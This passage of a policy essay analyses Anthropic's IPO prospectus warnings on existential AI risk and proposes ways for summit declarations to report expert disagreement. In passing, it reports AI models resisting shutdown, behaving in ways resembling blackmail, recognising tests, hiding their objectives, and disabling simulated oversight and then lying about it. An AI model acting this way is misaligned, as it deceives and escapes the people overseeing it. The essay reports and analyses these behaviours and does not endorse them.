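The rules require companies to disclose risks, but not how likely they are. Any figure would be an opinion, so *Omnicare* would apply to it. If Anthropic had put the chance of extinction at 1%, buyers' lawyers could have demanded internal messages to find out whether the signers believed it. They could also have asked why the company didn't mention that its head of alignment puts the chance above 10%. A figure of 25% would have been no more attractive to a company trying to sell shares. The word "could" avoids both problems, and nobody can prove it false in court. Fear of lawsuits therefore pushes companies towards the same vague wording that the cheap-talk model predicts.

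The law also measures danger by how much money a shareholder could lose. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, so a buyer can lose at most that much per share. A 10% chance of human extinction therefore lowers the expected value of a share by at most $8.30, the same as a 10% chance of bankruptcy. Because nobody would be alive to sue after an extinction, the warning is useful to Anthropic in smaller disasters, such as an accident or a scare that leads to harsh regulation and halves the share price. Without it, buyers could complain that the company had never told them how worried its own staff were.

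### What Anthropic told investors

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the prospectus's best-known passage in full. Anthropic writes that concerns have been raised "both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that this could happen if developers do not use appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse the systems or let them act with great autonomy.

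Read literally, the sentence is only about who has expressed concern. It would be true if a single employee had, and Hubinger and Marks had both done so in front of millions of people the month before. Anthropic does not say whether it agrees with them. The sincerity test in *Omnicare* therefore barely applies, because an executive who puts the risk at 25% and one who puts it at zero could both sign the sentence honestly.

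The words "within our organization" are still an admission, because Anthropic could have mentioned only outsiders. By October, though, leaving out its staff would have looked odd. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, dates Anthropic's first confidential draft to June. Companies have to publish such drafts before they market their shares, so comparing the June and October versions would show whether the admission came before Coxon's resignation or because of it.

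In other, more specific passages, Anthropic speaks for itself, warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report on a September draft, lists attempts to "resist shutdown" and behaviour "resembling blackmail" among the possibilities. Anthropic also told investors that its models may detect when they are being tested, which limits how well it can judge their safety.

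Anthropic says that some of these risks are already real. Its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help someone who wanted to build a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic probably uses the past tense because of legal liability. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing a kind of risk as merely possible when it had already come true. The threat of a lawsuit does seem to make companies more candid about matters of fact like these.

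The most revealing passage is about Anthropic's own research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying its models write much of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a further warning from page 28 that a flaw could compound from one version of Claude to the next "in ways that may be difficult to detect or remediate".

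Marks said in September that the plan, to the extent there was one, was to use AI to do alignment research. Seven weeks later, the company explained to investors how such a plan could fail. That explanation is better evidence of what people at Anthropic worry about than the sentence on extinction, because it describes a particular mechanism in the company's own product.

Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover. This passage must concern disasters that leave survivors, since insurance would be irrelevant if everyone were dead. Some of those survivors might never be compensated, but Anthropic presents the lack of coverage as a problem for the company.

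*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November, a week after the first filing. The amendment says that internal estimates indicate the company "may imminently meet" its scaling policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Outsiders previously had to infer this from evidence such as METR's measurements. But some investors would welcome the news, since a company whose AI speeds up its own research might pull ahead of its rivals.

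| Subject | What Anthropic's people said in public | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hubinger: more than 10% within a decade | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns |
| Alignment | Hubinger: no plan yet for superintelligence | Its ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
| Rogue agents | Amodei: a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI systems could act harmfully "at scale", with no date |
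| Speed of progress | Amodei: AI is helping to build its successors | It "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration |

### Playing the danger down, or breaking a taboo

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as a mundane problem. He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it plays down the danger "quite a lot", along with its willingness to pay for safety.

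The first two rows of the table support him, though the last one doesn't. A contrast within the filing also supports him. Anthropic uses the words "We believe" to introduce its prediction that AI will change the whole world economy quickly, and by more than electricity or the internet did. That wording makes the prediction the company's own opinion and exposes it to the sincerity test, so the lawyers evidently didn't object to bold predictions as such. But the company attributes the fear of extinction to unnamed people.

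Carpenter finds the same evasiveness in the passage about compounding flaws, where the stated consequence is that Anthropic's ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected". This criticism is less fair, because risk factors have to explain how a danger would hurt the business. Nearly all of them end this way, however serious the danger.

Most reporters were struck that the prospectus included the warning at all. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) said it had "the wildest IPO risk factors in history". Reuters could think of few companies, if any, that had told investors their technology might cause human extinction. Even a warning in the passive voice was therefore new, although the law had applied for decades to every listed company, including Alphabet, whose AI chief, Hassabis, signed the extinction statement in 2023.

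The length of the risk section, which several reporters also cited as a sign of how alarming it was, reflects lawyers' caution at least as much as executives' fears. Mills counted 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, but Meta went public in 2012. The second-longest section in her comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and isn't known for considering them an extinction risk.

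The prospectus suggests that wanting investors' money pushed Anthropic towards saying less about extinction, contrary to the theory that AI companies talk about it to impress investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, suggests that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. If so, Anthropic should have sounded most alarmed when addressing the people it wanted to buy its shares, but it was calmer with them than Hubinger had been on social media or Amodei in his essays. Lawyers would have toned down almost any draft, but they still let the company boast about the benefits.

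### A warning that requires nothing of anyone

A clear warning about a danger protects a company, because buyers can't easily complain later about a risk it disclosed, but it doesn't commit the company to reducing that danger. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) objects that securities law requires companies to warn the people who buy shares, while everyone else faces the same danger without being asked. Buyers still paid about $81 billion for the shares, which closed 17% higher on the first day.

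Chakravorti (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. He writes that Anthropic counts AI's risks to its shareholders but not the harm its products could do to other people. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover such harms. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, though Chakravorti says its disclosures so far describe effort more than results.

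He also noticed that Anthropic lists its own candour as a risk, because its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". Before the listing, an employee who posted an alarming estimate risked embarrassing the company, but now the post could also become evidence in a shareholder's lawsuit. If Anthropic's staff become quieter over the next few years, the reason may be legal caution rather than reduced concern about AI. Amodei, the chief executive, published his second essay on pacing after the listing, which suggests that the legal risk hasn't yet silenced him.

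### Slowing down with shareholders

Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but would wait for the whole industry to join in before carrying out the rest of its pacing plan. He describes recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan and says the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. In the draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

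The company did more alone than this suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that by the time Anthropic listed, it had disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to guard against theft. The company also warned that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors. The delay is probably the one Amodei announced on 30 November. If so, investors could have read about it at least 11 days earlier, and the jump in the share price on 30 November is even weaker evidence of what they thought of it. The other steps Anthropic took alone that day, five weeks after the October filing, suggest Mowshowitz was right that the company was understating what it would give up for safety.

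By Stuart Russell's account, AI executives excuse themselves by saying investors would fire them if they slowed down. The filing shows that Anthropic's new shareholders couldn't fire Amodei for that. According to the cover page, a Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake. A special share held by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. The directors must also weigh the public benefit against the shareholders' profits.

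But Anthropic has other reasons to fear a long pause. Rijo reports purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate, paying for these commitments would take 13 years of revenue. It has to grow quickly to meet these bills, whoever controls the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, accepts that the filing shows who can pause a release, but asks whether they would keep that authority if the company missed a revenue target.

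### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, went public in June 2026 under the same law. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was warning about extinction from AI before Anthropic existed. Reuters counted about 38 pages of risk factors in the 277-page main body of SpaceX's prospectus, compared with roughly 80 of 261 in Anthropic's draft. It mentions no comparable warning about humanity in SpaceX's prospectus. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so one would expect it to spend fewer pages on AI, but that wouldn't justify omitting extinction, which would end those businesses too.

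If SpaceX did leave out extinction, then the law doesn't require a company to name that risk even when its chief executive fears it. Anthropic's decision to name it would then reveal something about Anthropic, though perhaps only that its employees had made the subject impossible to avoid.

OpenAI has filed confidentially, and Parekh expects it to list next year. Its lawyers can now copy Anthropic's sentence, and they would attract attention if they omitted the subject. A similar sentence from OpenAI would therefore be weak evidence of what Altman believes. Different wording would be stronger evidence, especially if OpenAI wrote "we believe" where Anthropic wrote that others had raised concerns.

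In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) listed spoof risk factors for the two companies. In the first, management regards the collapse of civilisation as "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission". Anthropic's actual prospectus discusses many of the same risks, but its sentence on extinction omits management's view.

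## Ways to make summit texts follow expert concern

A company that reports other people's fears in a share offer without giving its own view, as Anthropic did, is being evasive. But in a summit declaration, a sentence about what experts think would improve on the Paris and New Delhi texts, provided it also gave some idea of how many experts share the fear, how many don't, and why they disagree.

### What a text should say when experts disagree

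In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, roughly half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. A declaration would misrepresent most of them if it called extinction likely or left the subject out.

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), part of a series that governments commissioned at Bletchley, is an example of how to describe expert concern accurately. It states that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly." Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. They disagree mainly about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it.

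A head of government can say this too. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK government, 2023), given six days before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak warned that humanity could lose control of AI "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" and added that "some experts think it will never happen at all". The summit declaration, which needed the consent of 27 other countries, included neither his plain warning nor the experts' doubt.

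A good objection to reporting disagreement is that "experts disagree" can become an excuse for doing nothing, as it was for tobacco companies for decades. Proportions make that excuse harder to use, because "about half of the researchers surveyed put the risk at 10% or more" is more difficult to dismiss than "some experts are worried", which would be true even if very few were. Bengio and colleagues also write "some", so a summit text would have to take its proportions from surveys, despite their faults.

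A government can accept the experts' view of how dangerous AI is without having to adopt their remedies. A machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of what a slowdown would cost or whether China would keep to an agreement.

### The climate panel, where governments approve every line

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses the example of climate change to argue that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has supplied that picture since 1990. Scientists write a long assessment and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. They can reword the summary, but not the chapters behind it.

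*Changing climate change*, a study of the "carbon budget", describes how one finding survived government opposition. Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so any temperature limit implies a fixed total of emissions. When delegates met in September 2013 to approve a summary, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed its reference to cumulative emissions. The reference stayed in, though it was reportedly the last part to be approved. The authors had expected trouble because of review comments and rumours, and had prepared their chapter accordingly.

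In the same assessment, the summary's text on international cooperation fared much worse. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who led the chapter on that subject, complained in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of this text, because any wording that made even one government uncomfortable had to be removed.

The difference probably arose because the carbon budget was a claim about physics, which the authors could defend from published research, while the section on cooperation touched on what governments were negotiating with one another. The Bletchley text similarly kept its warning but contained almost no commitments. Line-by-line approval of an AI report might therefore preserve a finding about what models can do but remove most of the substance from a passage about who should restrain them.

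Governments can also influence a text before they meet. *Defogging Climate Change Communication* suggests, based on one author's experience as a lead author of an IPCC chapter on health, that scientists may avoid clear statements because of critical comments on earlier drafts. This is one person's impression. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, by contrast, describes the IPCC's message as "increasingly alarmist and unified over time". Government approval of the summaries evidently didn't stop the warnings from getting stronger, but the evidence for warming was also getting stronger, and nobody knows what the summaries would have said without the approval process.

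In return, the IPCC gets acceptance, because a government that has approved every line of a summary can't easily dismiss it in the next negotiation. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* credits the panel with underpinning the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. But acceptance by a delegation doesn't mean that politicians at home have taken in the findings. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* found that British parliamentarians underestimate how soon global emissions have to peak, which is a central IPCC finding that their own government had approved.

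This procedure would be harder to apply to AI. The carbon budget was supported by a nearly straight line on a graph. An estimate of the chance of losing control of AI rests largely on judgement, so a government that disliked it could reasonably say that the science was unsettled. The IPCC's assessments of 2001, 2007 and 2013 also came six years apart, which is probably too slow for AI, since ChatGPT did not exist six years before the Bletchley summit.

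### The AI Safety Report, where the chair decides

Governments can comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report but cannot veto it. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), each country invited to Bletchley could nominate someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, tries to reach consensus with the panel and makes the decision himself if that fails. Panel members who still object can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

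The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* of May 2024 (Bengio, 2024) has a page headed "Differing views". The 2026 edition has no such page, which could mean that the panel agreed or that nobody thought its disagreements worth recording.

The 2026 report defines loss of control more carefully than any summit text has. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. This would require systems with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems lack the abilities. They also report that models in laboratory tests have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, and that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone has doubled about every seven months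 since 2019.

The annual report is based on evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the break-ins of July 2026. Even a report published every year can be out of date within months.

Governments don't approve the text, so they don't have to stand by it. It carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A US Commerce Department official was on the panel for the interim report, but the United States isn't among the countries listed in the 2026 edition.

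The summits made little use of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), partly because of its timing. The UK government (2025) published the first full edition on 29 January, and the Paris statement had reached its final wording by the next day. Governments' nominees had seen the report in draft, so officials could have known what was coming, but a report published that late is easy to ignore.

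Timing explains New Delhi less well. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 report saying that "safety and security remain critical priorities" and drew attention to its material on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Later that month his government published a declaration that mentions neither thresholds nor safety. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* describes a discussion of the science with ministers that moved into "urgent concern over autonomous agents and systemic risks". A foreword may be mere courtesy, but ministers were evidently willing to associate themselves with the report's findings. They left those findings out when they needed a text that everyone could sign.

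### The UN panel

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments even less say over wording. SpaceDaily describes it as an attempt to do for AI what the IPCC does for global warming, but no government approves the panel's text. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China and Russia voted in favour. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Shein's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (2026). Two of the members are American. Minkara notes that members serve until February 2029 and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

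The panel published its first findings in July 2026, three months after it first met. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI "are lacking", and that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more agency. Scientists from both US rivals and allies put their names to the report, although no member had to endorse every point.

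The mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. But the report's main passage on loss of control doesn't mention the experts who think it implausible. A text that 40 scientists broadly agreed on was therefore more alarming than Bengio's report and less informative about what experts as a whole believe. Removing the governments' veto isn't enough to produce an accurate account of the disagreement.

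The two AI reports are also less independent than they look, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be. Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the UN panel behind the other with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least four more members of the UN panel have worked on his report as writers or advisers. The General Assembly also barred the UN panel from discussing military AI.

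| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments propose them | The chair chooses writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints 40 members |
| Who settles the wording | Governments, line by line, for the summary | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| What a government can do about a sentence it dislikes | Block it | Have its nominee's objection printed | Complain |
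| What governments have accepted | The findings | The existence of the report | The existence of the panel |

Before the UN set up its panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise. An advisory council could change a report's wording, but only with a two-thirds majority for each change. The council would seek consensus on the whole report and, failing that, use a two-thirds vote. No single government could then delete a finding, and the votes would give the report some of the political backing that the IPCC has.

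But a large majority could still delete it. If most seats went to countries that care more about access to AI than about losing control of it, voting could weaken a report that one stubborn government would have protected.

### Getting round a veto

Ministers can receive a good scientific report and still sign a text that ignores it. When one or two governments block stronger wording, the simplest remedy is for the host to publish its own summary alongside the agreed declaration. Britain did this at Bletchley. But such a summary has only the host's authority, and Britain's didn't show how many governments supported each suggestion. A host could include those numbers, for example "18 of the 28 delegations supported this sentence".

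Summits can keep stronger wording in the agreed text by naming the members who reject it. The G20, the group of large economies, has done this at least twice. In 2017 its leaders' Hamburg declaration noted that the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement and said the other members considered the agreement irreversible. In February 2023 its finance ministers published two paragraphs on the war in Ukraine with a footnote saying Russia and China did not agree to them.

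The drawback of recording dissent in a footnote is that it makes dissent easier. A government that would have given way rather than let a summit fail, as Britain once did over pollution from power plants, can now opt out. A government might also refuse to sign anything that names it as the obstacle. Recorded dissent works best for statements about risk, where a text that 26 of 28 countries accept is nearly as useful as a unanimous one. It works badly for limits on training if the two dissenters are the countries that train the models.

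Smaller groups have the same weakness. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries and the EU backed a plan for testing models, but China did not take part. Singapore has tried a small group made up mainly of experts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out of a meeting in May whose participants included people from Huawei, several Chinese universities and Japan's AI Safety Institute. One government can organise such a meeting without anyone's permission. The participants can speak more freely than ministers, but they can't commit their governments to anything.

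### Asking delegates in private

A footnote won't help if delegates underestimate one another's concern, because nobody will propose the sentence. The host could instead poll delegates anonymously before drafting begins and publish only the totals. The General Assembly already elects members of the Security Council by secret ballot, partly so that countries can vote without fear of reprisal. The AI summits described here published no such poll.

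Delegates might answer a poll with their government's position instead of their own view, so the poll should ask for both. They might also exaggerate or hide their concern because they know the total will influence the text. With only 20 or 30 delegations, a near-unanimous result also reveals how almost everyone answered.

Delegates who don't answer also make the result uncertain. Suppose 20 of 30 delegates reply and 12 of them, or 60%, agree that loss of control is a serious risk. The true figure for all 30 could be anywhere from 40%, if the other ten all disagree, to 73%, if they all agree.

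### Promises that depend on others

Worried governments and companies may also keep quiet about limits on AI because they expect their rivals to keep racing. Publishing everyone's fears doesn't remove that reason, but a conditional pledge might, because it binds no signer until enough others have joined.

Treaties have long used conditions like this, taking effect only once enough countries have ratified them. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's emissions in 1990. Russia's ratification took it past the emissions threshold, and it came into force in 2005. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set a stricter condition, requiring ratification by all 44 countries it named, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

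Computing power would be a natural measure for AI, but an awkward one because two countries have most of it. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A pledge that took effect at 55% would bind the United States as soon as it joined, whatever China did. To guarantee that neither is bound without the other, the threshold would have to be above 85%, the share held by all countries except China. Either country could then stop the pledge from taking effect by staying out, as with the test ban. A conditional pledge makes it safe for a worried country to join, but it can't make an unwilling one join. A government that expects the condition never to be met can also sign just to win praise.

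Outside verification addresses the suspicion that others will cheat. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades, but it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War because it mainly visited places that Iraq had declared. For AI, Anthropic has let evaluators in, and the companies in the White House Accord are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Both are early trials that depend on the companies' cooperation.

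It is much easier for inspectors to check whether a large training run is under way, or whether a company reported an incident, than whether a model is safe. The UN panel calls verifying that AI works as intended an open challenge, and Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Verification also requires commitments specific enough for an inspector to establish that a government has broken them. The commitment to "as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI is too vague for that.

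### Telling the causes apart

A summit host needs to know why its text is weak before it can choose a remedy. Suppose it asks 200 experts and the delegates of 30 governments whether they agree that "there is at least a 5% chance that people will permanently lose control of advanced AI by 2050." Everyone answers anonymously, and the delegates also guess what share of the other delegates agree. The figures below are invented.

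| Experts who agree | Delegates who agree | Delegates' average guess | Final declaration | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | Silent | Delegates reject the experts' view or haven't heard it |
| 60% | 60% | 25% | Silent | Pluralistic ignorance |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Silent | A veto, or political or financial pressure |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Reports the experts' split but sets no limits | Competition |
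| 20% | 20% | 20% | Warns that loss of control is likely | Exaggeration |

If only 20% of delegates share the experts' concern and the delegates know this, a summit text that omits the concern reflects their views accurately. Publishing the poll would change nothing, and the chair would have little hidden support to report in a summary. Someone would have to brief the delegates, as ControlAI does with British politicians, and they may still disagree afterwards.

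When 60% of a group agree with a statement but expect only 25% of the group to agree, publishing the actual figure could be enough to bring a summit text closer to their views. The gap between the actual and expected figures has to be larger than it would be if unsure people had just guessed close to 50%.

If delegates agree and know that they agree, but the text still omits the statement, the host needs to ask whether their governments would accept a sentence reporting how experts are divided. If 27 of the 30 say yes, three governments are blocking it, and recording their dissent in a footnote would solve the problem. If only eight say yes, although 18 delegates personally agree with the statement, politics or money is a better explanation than a veto. Recording dissent would then make little sense, because the footnote would have to name 22 governments.

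A declaration that describes the danger well but sets no limits might reflect governments' fear of falling behind rivals, or a sincere belief that limits would do more harm than good. To find out which, the host could ask each government whether it would accept a verified limit that also bound its rivals. Governments held back by competition should say yes.

This example also simplifies the experts. An overall figure of 60% depends on whom the host counts as an expert, as Karger's study showed. The host should decide that before it sees the answers.

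### The Manchester Compact and the next AI summit

Britain will have a chance to try some of this in 2027. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, and presented the country as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact. He warned that the technology could outpace human oversight (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, 2026). Leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

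EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for people to be able to intervene in what AI systems do, for companies to report incidents, and for independent safety checks. Human control is the most prominent of these principles and the least revealing, because a government can agree that humans must stay in control whatever it thinks of the danger. A sentence about how likely experts think that danger is would be harder to agree on but would tell readers much more. Incident reports and independent checks are also more useful, because outsiders could see whether they happened.

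The G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a *Politico* story of early December, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. It also mentions a "coalition of the willing", which could agree a text without the least enthusiastic government. But if the United States stayed out, the agreement would exclude the country with three-quarters of the computing power in the UN panel's estimate. For the passage on risk, it would be better to follow the Hamburg summit's example by keeping the sentence and recording which governments reject it.

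Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham also wants the international agreement to come before any dedicated British law, although he faces pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home. A British law could do little about models that American companies train in America. But waiting lets the most reluctant member of the G20 delay rules that Britain could pass alone, and passing them would be the most convincing evidence that Burnham means what he says.

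The experts' timetable could suit Manchester better than it suited Paris. The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). If it appears by the summer, British officials could ask the panel for a page on what experts agree on, what they dispute, and what share hold each view, and circulate it before writing the first draft.

An anonymous poll would be easier at the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley, which Switzerland is due to host in Geneva in 2027, than at the G20. The G20 has only 21 members, including the European and African Unions, so a delegate there might worry that colleagues would guess their answers. If nearly as many countries attend the Geneva summit as the 87 that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, individual answers will be much easier to hide. The Swiss would only need to send out a short questionnaire, which they could do before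 delegates start negotiating the wording.
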